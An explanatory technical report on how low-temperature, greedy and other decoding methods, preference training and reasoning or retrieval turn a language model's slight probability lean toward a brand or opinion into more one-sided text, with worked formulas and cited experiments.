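# How low-temperature decoding and preference training amplify a language model's slight preferences

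## What does it mean that a model leans 60 percent towards a brand or a view?

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Software picks one piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. When several answers would be acceptable, the model seldom gives them equal probability. It may give somewhat more probability to one shoe brand than to its rival, or to agreeing with a policy than to disagreeing. A slight imbalance might lead to text that favours one option nearly every time, and it might grow when developers train later models on that text.

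### From a request to a probability

Suppose a user types "Recommend a running shoe brand. Reply with the name only." The model assigns a probability of 60 percent to brand A, 40 percent to brand B, and a negligible share to everything else. This invented example has only two brands to keep the arithmetic short.

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. For each token the model computes a score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results:

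p(A) = e^(logit of A) / (e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B))

If the logits are 2.405 for A and 2 for B, raising e to each logit gives about 11.08 and 7.39, and 11.08 divided by their sum is 0.60. Logits of 0.405 and 0 also give 60 percent, because the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. That gap, 0.405, is the log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which here is 0.6/0.4. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 90 percent has 2.197, and 99 percent has 4.595. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore takes almost six times as large a change in the gap as going from 50 to 60 percent.

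In this report, a model's lean towards an option is that option's share of the probability the model gives to it and its rivals in a stated context. If a model gives A 30 percent, B 20 percent, and the other half to openings such as "It depends", it leans 60 percent towards A over B. The definition leaves out other continuations because real distributions have long tails. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the words "I am sleepy. I start a pot of" are followed by "coffee" with a probability of 0.661, "water" with 0.119, "tea" with 0.057 and, far down the list, "happy" with about four in a million. A lean does not imply that the model likes the option.

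Many brand names take more than one token. The probability of the whole name is then the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, scores brands by adding up the logarithms of those probabilities and combining the common spellings of a name. Views are harder to score because a model can express agreement in many wordings, so researchers usually fix a statement and reduce each answer to agreement or disagreement. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, use 239 statements from European voting advice applications, including a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 60 percent and "disagree" 40 percent on that statement leans by the same amount as the model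 with the shoes.

The "stated context" in the definition matters because a model's preference can change with the question. Parikh asked 102 models about brands. The usual answer was Nike when the models were asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they were asked to recommend one. The claim that a model "leans towards A" is therefore incomplete without the question.

### From a probability to text

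Decoding is the procedure that turns the probabilities into text, and whoever runs the model can change it without changing the model itself. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability. The dart is equally likely to land anywhere on the line. In the running example, A's piece takes up 60 percent of the line and B's takes up 40. In plain sampling, the token whose piece the dart hits is chosen, while greedy decoding always takes the longest piece. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax, which resizes the pieces before the throw. A temperature below 1 lengthens the long pieces at the expense of the short ones, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature above 1 makes them more even. As the temperature approaches 0, the result approaches greedy decoding.

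Whether a model should sample in proportion to its probabilities or always give the likeliest answer depends on the use. By Aboulalaâ's standard, a model should write a continuation 45 percent of the time if it is correct in 45 percent of similar contexts, and always writing it over-represents it. That standard suits shoe brands and contested opinions, where more than one answer is acceptable, but it suits arithmetic poorly. A model that gives 60 percent probability to the correct sum and 40 percent to a wrong one will be right more often if it always gives the likelier answer.

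### Three things that "60 percent" can measure

Statements about a model's preferences often run together three quantities, and in the running example all three can come out at 60 percent.

A 60 percent lean can mean that the model assigns a probability of 60 percent to the brand or view on a single prompt. Anyone with access to the logits can compute this probability without generating any text. Decoding settings don't affect it, because decoding starts from the probabilities the model has already assigned.

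Another measure is the share of A over many samples of that same prompt. At temperature 1, this share slowly settles at 60 percent. It will usually be between 50 and 70 percent after a hundred samples, and between 57 and 63 percent after a thousand. Parikh runs each one-name question eight times per model and category. In about 41 percent of such batches, a model with a true 60 percent lean would not pick A more than half the time. One batch is therefore too small to establish one model's lean, but Parikh's findings rest on the whole panel, where that noise largely averages out. Unlike the probability itself, the share over samples also depends on the decoding setting.

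Outsiders often have only this second quantity, because many commercial services do not expose the logits. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, therefore treat a recommendation as a probability distribution, which they estimate by sending the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh session. Their main measure is the share of the resulting lists in which a brand appears among the first k names. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) likewise counts whether a brand appears in an answer at all. But one answer can include several brands. If A and B both appear in every list of five, both score 100 percent whatever the lean between them, so these figures cannot be converted into a lean without information about rank.

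The third quantity is the share of A over many different prompts. It comes closest to what a population of users meets, because people ask in different words and with different needs. One user has wide feet and another runs on trails, and Malthouse and colleagues find that stating such needs changes which brands a model mentions. Two models can have about the same share of A even if their probabilities on each prompt are very different. Over a hundred prompts, one model might give A a probability of 60 percent every time, while another gives A virtually 100 percent on sixty prompts and B virtually 100 percent on the other forty. Sampled once per prompt at temperature 1, both write A about sixty times. Repeating each prompt would reveal the difference, because only the first model's answers would vary between runs. The difference matters because a decoding rule acts on the probabilities for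 each prompt, not on their average over prompts.

Good designs vary the prompt and also sample each version of it repeatedly. Ceron and colleagues put every statement into 72 versions by combining six wordings with twelve instructions. They drew 30 answers to each version at temperature 1, for a total of 2,160 per statement, and averaged them into a stance score between −1 and 1. A score near 0 can come from a model that gives mixed answers to every version, or from one that answers each version consistently but switches sides with the wording. Checking whether the 30 answers to each version agree distinguishes the two cases.

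### How a model comes to lean

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters so that it gives high probability to the actual next token throughout a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Its probabilities approximate frequencies in the training text. If token A follows a given context 60 percent of the time, the training error is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60 percent in that context. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token training on requests paired with suitable answers.

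Preference training comes after that and uses comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to one request and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Recipes vary in what they add. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, describes training a family of open models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), comes with a public copy of the model from every stage, so outsiders can measure the same lean before and after each stage.

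A lean can enter at any of these stages. Uneven training text is the most obvious source. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* cites earlier research in which models recalled names in proportion to their frequency in pretraining text, which would favour brands that people write about often. Malthouse and colleagues find limited evidence that a brand's prominence in recommendations follows its conventional popularity. They find that prominence is more closely associated with search interest and online conversation.

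Ceron and colleagues counted between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the training sets of three open model families. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation does not show that the text produced the stances. But most of the base models already show the pattern, and they have had no preference training, so that training cannot be its only source.

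Raters have their own tastes, which a reward model can pass on. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a "typicality bias" in preference data, meaning that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points to research in which raters' identity, beliefs and cultural background shape their labels, and adds that their working conditions may also shift what they reward. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) finds that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. Raters can also be models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the preference pairs for Tulu 3, one of the open models in Parikh's study. Parikh suspects that judge models of this kind are the source of the taste for certain brands, but says he does not know.

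Someone can also plant text in the training data to favour a product or an opinion. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) demonstrated this early, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces how it can happen through public web comments. Decoding uses only the model's probabilities, so it treats a lean from planted text the same as one from ordinary text.

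### The argument in three claims

The argument for worrying about a 60 percent lean rests on three claims, each building on the last. The first is that with greedy or low-temperature decoding, the model writes A in more than 60 percent of answers, even though its probabilities have not changed. The second is that preference training has exaggerated the lean before decoding begins, so a base model's 60 percent has already grown by the time the assistant is finished, and even plain sampling at temperature 1 produces A too often. The third is that these one-sided answers enter the training text of the next model, which starts from a higher probability for A that decoding and preference training then exaggerate again. Any such step, in decoding or training, that raises the share of the most likely option and lowers the others is commonly called sharpening.

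Testing the claim about decoding requires comparing the probability the model gives A on a prompt with the share of A in samples from that prompt. Testing the claim about preference training requires comparing that probability before and after the training, and testing the claim about compounding requires comparing it across successive models.

The claims about decoding and preference training can be true or false independently of each other, but compounding requires some sharpening. Without it, a model that writes A in exactly 60 percent of its answers passes on the same 60 percent to its successor, apart from random variation. Even with sharpening, the effect depends on how much of the successor's training text was written by models.

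## How do greedy and low-temperature decoding turn 60 percent into nearly 100?

When a model chooses between two brands with one-token names, anyone who knows its probabilities can calculate exactly how temperature changes them, so checking the claim about decoding requires no experiment. Greedy decoding turns a 60 percent lean into 100 percent, but the low temperatures in everyday use leave it far below that. The lean reaches 95 percent only at a temperature of about 0.14.

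### The temperature formula

Write z(A) and z(B) for the logits of the two brands. Dividing both by the temperature T before softmax gives A the new probability

p′ = e^(z(A)/T) / (e^(z(A)/T) + e^(z(B)/T))

Now e^(z/T) is the same number as e^z raised to the power 1/T, and e^z is proportional to the token's original probability. Temperature therefore raises each original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If A starts with probability p and B with the rest, the formula becomes

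p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T))

Dividing p′ by 1−p′ cancels their shared denominator and gives the odds, p′/(1−p′) = (p/(1−p))^(1/T). Taking logarithms shows that the new log-odds are the old log-odds divided by T. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, and a temperature of 0.1 multiplies them by ten. In the running example, the odds on A are 3 to 2, so at a temperature of 0.5 they become 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 percent.

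The table gives the percentage of answers that name A, for four different leans.

| Temperature | Log-odds multiplied by | 51 percent lean | 55 percent lean | 60 percent lean | 90 percent lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51 | 55 | 60 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 51 | 57 | 64 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 52 | 60 | 69 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 55 | 73 | 88 | over 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 60 | 88 | 98 | over 99.9 |
| Greedy | no limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

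A temperature of 0.7, which many people would call low, raises a 60 percent preference to 64 percent and a 90 percent preference to 96 percent. Common settings therefore make strong preferences close to unanimous and leave slight ones roughly unchanged. Raising a 51 percent preference to 95 percent would require a temperature of about 0.014, which is practically greedy decoding.

Aboulalaâ describes a way to draw tokens, the Gumbel-max trick, that helps explain why the temperature has to be so low. For each token, the software multiplies an independent random number by the temperature and adds the result to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the same probabilities as the formula. Brand A's logit is 0.405 higher than B's, so B is picked only when its random addition exceeds A's by more than 0.405. The difference between the two additions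 has a standard deviation of about 1.8 times the temperature. At a temperature of 0.7 that is 1.27, about three times A's lead, so B is still picked often. At 0.1 it is 0.18, less than half of A's lead, and B is hardly ever picked.

### Greedy decoding as a threshold

At a temperature of exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software skips it and decodes greedily. A model that gives A 51 percent then picks A every time, as does a model that gives it 60 or 99 percent, so readers can't tell from the output how strong the preference was.

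Because greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, a small change in the model can reverse its output when two answers are nearly tied. If an update moves A from 49 to 51 percent and B from 51 to 49, every answer to that prompt switches from B to A. At temperature 1, the same update would change about two answers in a hundred. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the genders that models associate with places, describes how a temperature near zero widens the gap between answers about a man and about a woman even when their log-probabilities are almost equal, and often favours whichever scored slightly higher.

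With more than two options, the favourite does not even need a majority. Suppose a model gives brand A 30 percent and each of seven other brands 10 percent. Greedy decoding names A every time, although the other brands have 70 percent between them. Lowering the temperature also raises the favourite's share faster here than in the two-brand example, because A is three times as likely as each rival. Its share rises from 30 percent to 41 at a temperature of 0.7, 56 at 0.5 and 97 at 0.2. The rise is slower when a rival is close behind. If one rival had 29 percent, then at a temperature of 0.2 it would still get about 46 of every 100 answers that named either it or A, whereas greedy decoding would give it none.

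The two-option formula also holds for any pair of tokens in a longer list, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on their own logits. So A's share of the answers that name either brand follows the table even when openings such as "It depends" have half of the probability. But whether greedy decoding names A at all depends on those openings. If "It" alone has 50 percent, every greedy answer starts with "It".

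A longer text contains many such choices. Suppose an article makes ten independent choices between brands A and B, each with a 60 percent chance of A at temperature 1. At that temperature, about one article in 165 picks A all ten times. At a temperature of 0.2, about 29 percent do, and under greedy decoding all of them do, so readers never see B.

### Truncation: top-k and nucleus sampling

Plain sampling reproduces the model's probabilities, but developers use other methods, even for questions with several good answers, because they produce better text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, and compared decoding methods against human writing. They found that plain sampling gave incoherent text. They blamed the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each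 have a tiny probability but together come up too often. If this tail holds 3 percent of the probability at every step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one implausible token, and the model has to continue from it.

Truncation removes the least probable tokens before the model samples one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In the two-brand example, a k of 2 or more leaves the brands at 60 and 40 percent, and a k of 1 is greedy decoding.

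Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, which adds tokens from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, brand A contributes only 0.6, so B stays in and the split remains 60 to 40. With any cut-off up to 0.6, A is enough by itself and the model always picks it. Aboulalaâ gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range, where a slight lean between two options does not change.

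Truncation can remove a minority option altogether, though it never changes the ratios between the tokens it keeps. If A has 60 percent, B 30 and C 10, a cut-off of 0.9 stops after B, so C disappears from the output and A's share rises to 67 percent. When there are only two options, the same cut-off turns a preference of 90 percent or more into 100 percent.

Developers often combine temperature with truncation, usually applying the temperature first, and the two can amplify a lean more than either alone. At a temperature of 0.2, a 60 percent lean toward A becomes 88 percent, which is still below a cut-off of 0.9, so B remains possible. Below a temperature of about 0.18, A passes 90 percent and the cut-off removes B. The combination has more effect on stronger leans. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a temperature of 0.7 with a cut-off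 of 0.9 on three open models, explaining that greedy decoding would collapse the answers into a single one. With those settings, a 60 percent lean between two options rises only to 64 percent, but any lean above about 82 percent still becomes unanimous because the temperature raises it past 90 percent and the cut-off then removes the other option.

*How far can bias go?* (2024), which traces gender bias from training data to a model's output, compares four settings that cover much of ordinary practice: plain sampling, top-k with k at 40, a nucleus cut-off of 0.9, and a temperature of 0.7. For the two shoe brands, the first three leave the preference at 60 percent and the temperature of 0.7 raises it to 64, so the claim that decoding turns 60 percent into nearly 100 is wrong for these settings.

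### Beam search

Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose brand A has a one-token name and a probability of 40 percent. Brands B and C have probabilities of 35 and 25 percent, and their names start with the same token. That shared token has a probability of 60 percent, so greedy decoding picks it and then completes the more likely of the two names, B. It names B every time, even though A is the most probable brand.

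Beam search looks further ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, extending each by one token, and retaining the most probable results. If it keeps two partial texts, it has both A and the shared token after the first step. After the second step, it compares the complete names, which have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent, and chooses A, the most probable.

Beam search can also reverse a model's preference, because it scores whole texts. Suppose a model names A 60 percent of the time and then explains the choice with one of ten equally likely sentences, so that each complete answer has a probability of 6 percent. It names B the other 40 percent of the time, and half of those answers continue with the same stock sentence, which gives that complete answer a probability of 20 percent. A wide enough beam search returns this answer, which names B, every time. Researchers call such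 methods mode-seeking, because the mode is the statistical term for the most probable outcome. The mode can differ depending on whether the outcomes are tokens, names or whole answers.

Beam search was long the usual method for translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output. It does badly in open-ended writing, where Holtzman and colleagues found that it got stuck in loops because each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Aboulalaâ reports that developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026. Few chat answers today are one-sided because of beam search.

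### Majority voting

Some systems sample several answers to a question and return only the most common one. This suits arithmetic for the same reason that greedy decoding does. For a question about shoe brands, it amplifies the model's slight preference, even if every answer comes from plain sampling at temperature 1.

With five independent samples, A wins the vote if it appears at least three times. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five appearances are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so A wins about 68 percent of the time. With 101 samples, A wins about 98 percent of the time. In the two-brand case, voting over five samples has about the same effect as a temperature of 0.53, and voting over 101 has about the same effect as a temperature of 0.1. With a very large number of samples, A wins virtually every time, as it does with greedy decoding.

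Voting adds up finished answers, so ten different wordings of a recommendation for A all count for A, whereas greedy decoding compares single tokens and doesn't add together different wordings of the same answer. Because people and models express the same view in many ways, voting amplifies the model's overall lean more reliably.

### What experiments have found

Researchers observed this effect before chat assistants existed. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) compared plain sampling with beam search in German-to-English translation, where a system may have to choose between "he" and "she". When the human translation used "she", sampling produced a female pronoun 35 percent of the time and beam search 4 percent. For "her", the figures were 33 percent and 2 percent. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than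 sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

Those figures may overstate the effect of search alone. Roberts and colleagues wanted both systems to have the same score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Search raises that score a lot, so they stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of search with the effect of undertraining.

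Their other test avoids this problem. Using fully trained models, they lowered the temperature from 1 towards 0 and then applied beam search, in several translation directions. The output shifted towards male pronouns in translations into English, where male pronouns were more common in the training text. It shifted towards the female pronoun in translations from English into German, because German "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is therefore the more frequent word. A preference for more frequent words explains both shifts, while a fixed bias against women could not explain the shift in German.

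Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, came closer to measuring a model's preference between two readings of the same words. They gave models the beginnings of ambiguous sentences, such as "The employees understood the contract". The contract may be what the employees understood, as in a sentence that ends "very well", or the subject of a new clause, as in one that ends "would be changed". Aina and Linzen drew 100 completions for each beginning, used a grammar parser to sort them into the two readings, and repeated this with other decoding settings.

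The reading with a new clause was the less preferred one. The table gives that reading's average percentage for two models, GPT-2 and an older type of network called an LSTM.

| Decoding setting | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 27 | 19 |
| Nucleus cut-off of 0.9 | 24 | 18 |
| Nucleus cut-off of 0.6 | 22 | 15 |
| Temperature of 0.75 | 24 | 15 |
| Temperature of 0.6 | 23 | 14 |
| Beam search | 25 | 10 |

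Every setting moved both models in the expected direction, but not very far. If every sentence had the average preference and a single token decided the reading, the formula would lower GPT-2's 27 percent to 16 at a temperature of 0.6, and the LSTM's 19 percent to 8. The measured figures were 23 and 14. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between sentences, since some favoured the less common reading from the start. The rest may come from the number of words that can begin each reading, because temperature acts on each word separately rather than on each reading as a whole.

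The beam-search figures also differ in meaning from the others. Aina and Linzen kept one completion for each of the 20 sentences, so 25 percent means five sentences. Each sentence now had only one reading, even though the average across sentences had hardly changed.

In studies of recent models, lower temperatures also went with more skewed answers. In *B-score* (2025), Vo, Taesiri and colleagues asked eight models the same questions many times, each time in a new conversation. When asked for a random digit, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 7 about 70 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an even spread. The researchers found skewed answers at several temperatures, most often at 0. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models choose travel destinations for two personas at three airports, with temperatures from 0.1 to 1. For all six pairs of persona and airport,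 the five leading destinations lost share as the temperature rose.

Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested the formula most directly in *Who Gets Unmasked?*. They studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in an order the software chooses. The models wrote short stories about people in 60 occupations. For each prompt, the researchers compared the log-odds of the probability the model gave to a female protagonist with the log-odds of the share of finished stories that had one. A slope of 1 between the two means the stories follow the model's probabilities, and a slope of 2 means decoding has doubled the log-odds. The formula predicts a slope of 1/T.

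When the model LLaDA ran with software that chose which blank to fill regardless of the word drawn for it, the slope fell roughly as 1/T as the temperature T rose from 0.3 to 1.3. The slope reached 1 at a temperature somewhat below 1, rather than exactly at 1. The text had also deteriorated by then, so anyone who uses temperature alone to get proportionate answers from this model has to accept bad writing. At temperature 1, the text scored 1.72 out of 5 for fluency, and 87 percent of outputs contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

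LLaDA's default software instead draws a word for every blank and keeps the draws with the highest probability, so a less likely pronoun has a smaller chance of being kept even once drawn. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds on the likelier option by about 2.3, which would take a 60 percent lean to 78 percent before any effect of temperature. The slope stayed above 1.4 at every temperature they tried. The order in which the software fills the blanks can even reverse the lean. For stories about managers, the model gave women a probability of 66 percent, but the default software wrote a woman in only 21 percent of stories, because it filled in surrounding words that favoured a man before it reached the first pronoun. So, unlike with the token-by-token models behind most chat assistants, a temperature of 1 does not guarantee that a diffusion model produces text in proportion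 to its probabilities.

Che and colleagues also ran one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Women were the protagonists in 78.6 percent of its stories at temperature 1 and in 81.7 percent under greedy decoding. If a single token had decided the protagonist's gender, and every prompt had given a woman a 79 percent chance at that token, greedy decoding would have produced only women. The average over many prompts can barely change when some prompts favour women and others favour men.

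## When does a 60 percent lean fail to produce one-sided text?

Four conditions can keep a slight lean from producing nearly unanimous text. The prompts may vary (as in Qwen's stories), the favoured option may have several wordings, the model may reason or read web pages before it answers, or the software might not use a low temperature. The last condition now applies to many commercial models, because Anthropic and Google no longer let customers change the temperature on their newest models, and OpenAI doesn't allow it on at least some of its own.

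### Prompts that favour different options

The size of A's lead doesn't affect greedy decoding, so A's share over many prompts is the fraction of prompts on which A's log-odds are above zero.

An illustrative model shows how much this fraction depends on the differences between prompts. Suppose A's log-odds vary from prompt to prompt along a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0.405. A prompt exactly at the mean then has a 60 percent lean. If the standard deviation is σ, the fraction of prompts on which A leads is

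Φ(0.405/σ)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The table gives the results for three values of σ.

| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Lean towards A on the middle two-thirds of prompts | Percentage of answers naming A at temperature 1 | Percentage naming A under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54 to 66 percent | 60 | 95 |
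| 1 | 36 to 80 percent | 58 | 66 |
| 3 | 7 to 97 percent | 55 | 55 |

The bell curve and the three standard deviations are assumptions, not estimates for any real model. Under them, greedy decoding produces one-sided text only when the lean is both slight and consistent across prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the model slightly favours A on almost every prompt, and greedy decoding adds 35 percentage points to A's share. With a standard deviation of 3, the model already strongly favours either A or B on most prompts, so greedy decoding changes A's share very little.

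Even in that last case, each prompt taken alone gives one-sided text, and B appears only because people word their prompts differently. Two people who send the same prompt get the same brand, and a website that publishes a thousand answers to one prompt names the same brand in all of them.

Real models show differences of this kind. Aina and Linzen also tested openings in which one word could be a noun or a verb. For example, "Mary thinks that the pants suit" can continue with "is pretty" or "me well". On average, both of their models preferred the noun by about 60 to 40, but the preference varied widely between sentences. For another kind of ambiguity, the less common reading averaged only 3 or 4 percent and stayed close to zero throughout. They did not repeat their comparison of decoding settings on these sentences. If the model above holds, greedy decoding would move the average much less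 for the noun-or-verb openings than a uniform 60 percent lean would suggest. The same caution applies to brands, since those answers also vary with the prompt.

### An option with several wordings

Decoding acts on tokens, and the same brand or opinion can begin with different tokens. Suppose that B is now the favourite with 60 percent and A has 40. The model writes B's name either in capitals or in ordinary lettering, and the two spellings begin with different tokens that have 30 percent each. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, so it names A every time despite the model's 60 percent lean towards B.

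Lowering the temperature moves the text in the same direction by degrees. If B's total probability p is divided equally among n opening tokens, and A's probability of 1−p rests on one, the odds on B at temperature T are

n × (p/n)^(1/T) / (1−p)^(1/T)

Taking logarithms splits this into two parts:

log-odds of B at temperature T = (original log-odds of B)/T − (1/T − 1) × ln n

The first part is the amplification that the temperature formula predicts for a single token. The second is a penalty for having n wordings, which disappears when n or T is 1. With two wordings, B's share falls from 60 percent to 53 at a temperature of 0.5, 32 at 0.2 and 10 at 0.1, and B loses its majority at about 0.42. With one wording, lowering the temperature to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would raise B's share to 69, 88 and 98 percent.

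This is more likely to happen with opinions than with brands. A model can agree with a proposal by starting with "Yes", "I agree", "Absolutely" or a restatement of the proposal, while most of its disagreement might start with "No". The number of possible wordings grows quickly with length. In Aina and Linzen's experiment, on average at least 98 percent of an opening's completions were distinct, although they all reflected one of two readings. Researchers who make a model choose between the words "agree" and "disagree" remove this variety, so their results can be misleading about how a low temperature would affect the same opinion in ordinary prose.

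It is tempting to think of temperature as sharpening the probabilities of whole answers, but the software rescales only the next token, one step at a time. The difference can be large. Suppose B has a single spelling and 60 percent, and the model follows it with one of ten equally likely reasons. A has 40 percent, and the same reason always follows. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares probabilities before rescaling them, three methods give these results:

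- Ordinary token-by-token decoding squares 0.6 and 0.4 at the first step, so B gets 69 percent. The later choice among reasons cannot alter that.
- Sharpening complete texts squares ten probabilities of 0.06 and one of 0.4. B's ten texts together get 0.036 and A's single text gets 0.16, which leaves B with 18 percent.
- Sharpening brands adds up all the texts that name B before squaring, and B gets 69 percent again.

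Token-by-token decoding avoids the loss in the second method because it rescales the probabilities again after the brand. The squared probabilities of the ten reasons add up to 0.1, and dividing by that sum restores exactly what B lost by having ten continuations. This doesn't correct for the two spellings, because the model chooses the spelling and the brand at the same step. The simple formula therefore predicts how ordinary temperature sharpens a lean between two brands only when a single token decides the brand and each brand has one token at that step.

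### Reasoning and retrieved pages

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide to such models, they may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. That text may already determine which brand the model names in its answer.

Suppose the reasoning, sampled at temperature 1, comes out in favour of A 60 percent of the time and in favour of B 40 percent of the time. The model then names the brand it has just argued for with a probability of 99 percent. A's overall probability is a sum over every possible reasoning text r:

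P(A) = sum over r of P(r) × P(A given r)

A's share here is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 59.8 percent. If the software decodes only the final answer greedily, that share rises to just 60 percent, because the randomness came before the final answer, where greedy decoding did not apply.

A low temperature throughout the reasoning can make the model always give the answer it would otherwise give less often. Suppose the model starts with cushioning 40 percent of the time, which leads it to B, and with price or durability 30 percent of the time each, both of which lead it to A. A again has 60 percent overall. But greedy decoding always takes the most likely first step, which is cushioning, so it arrives at B every time. It failed to select the brand with two spellings for the same reason.

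Reasoning also makes the lean harder to measure. A researcher who looks up the probability of the brand name after a single reasoning text will find 99 percent and may mistake it for a strong lean. To find the 60 percent, the researcher has to sample many reasoning texts and average the probabilities.

Experiments on arithmetic confirm that sampled reasoning can change the final answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, ran seven models 128 times each at temperature 1 on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The gap between a model's best and worst run was 2.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and 13.4 for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Different lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer on these problems because each has a correct one. Answers to a question about shoe brands, which has no correct answer, could vary more, but the experiment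 did not test that.

Web search can similarly settle the choice, because the pages it adds to the prompt can replace the model's original lean with a new one. Suppose a model with a 60 percent lean towards A gives 95 percent to whichever brand the retrieved pages favour, and 70 percent of searches return pages that favour B. A's share is then 32 percent at temperature 1 and 30 percent under greedy decoding, so the sources have reversed the lean and decoding hardly matters. If every search returned pages that favour B, 95 percent of the answers would name B even at temperature 1, so retrieval alone can produce one-sided text in favour of a brand the model would not otherwise prefer.

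### The settings that current services allow

Much of the newest commercial software no longer offers the low temperatures in the simple argument. Google is the clearest example. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives 1.0 as the default temperature, strongly recommends keeping it, and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Google removed the choice in later models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model's service ignores any custom temperature, top-k or top-p value. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists all three settings as deprecated and tells developers to remove them.

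Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p value, though Anthropic told developers not to set both. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, a request with any non-default value for temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Customers therefore cannot lower the temperature, and the guide does not state the default.

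OpenAI's policy is harder to determine. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes controls for the amount of reasoning and the length of the answer but does not mention temperature. The company's developer forum has more direct evidence. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried a temperature of 0.1 on GPT-5 nano got an error message saying that the model supports only the default value of 1. According to a user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off, as it is by default. These users tested particular models, so their results do not establish a rule for the GPT-6 series.

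Where a company has fixed the temperature at 1, decoding does not exaggerate a slight lean, except through any truncation the service applies. It can still do so in older models and in open models, which people run on their own computers with whatever settings they like. The companies' guides describe the interface that other firms' software uses, and the settings in the companies' own chat apps may differ.

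Reasoning has become harder to avoid. Claude Opus 5 reasons unless the customer turns it off, whereas Opus 4.8 did so only on request. OpenAI rejects requests to turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and the lowest reasoning setting on Gemini 3.8 Flash is "low". For these models, the probability assigned to a brand name immediately after the question often does little to predict the answer users see.

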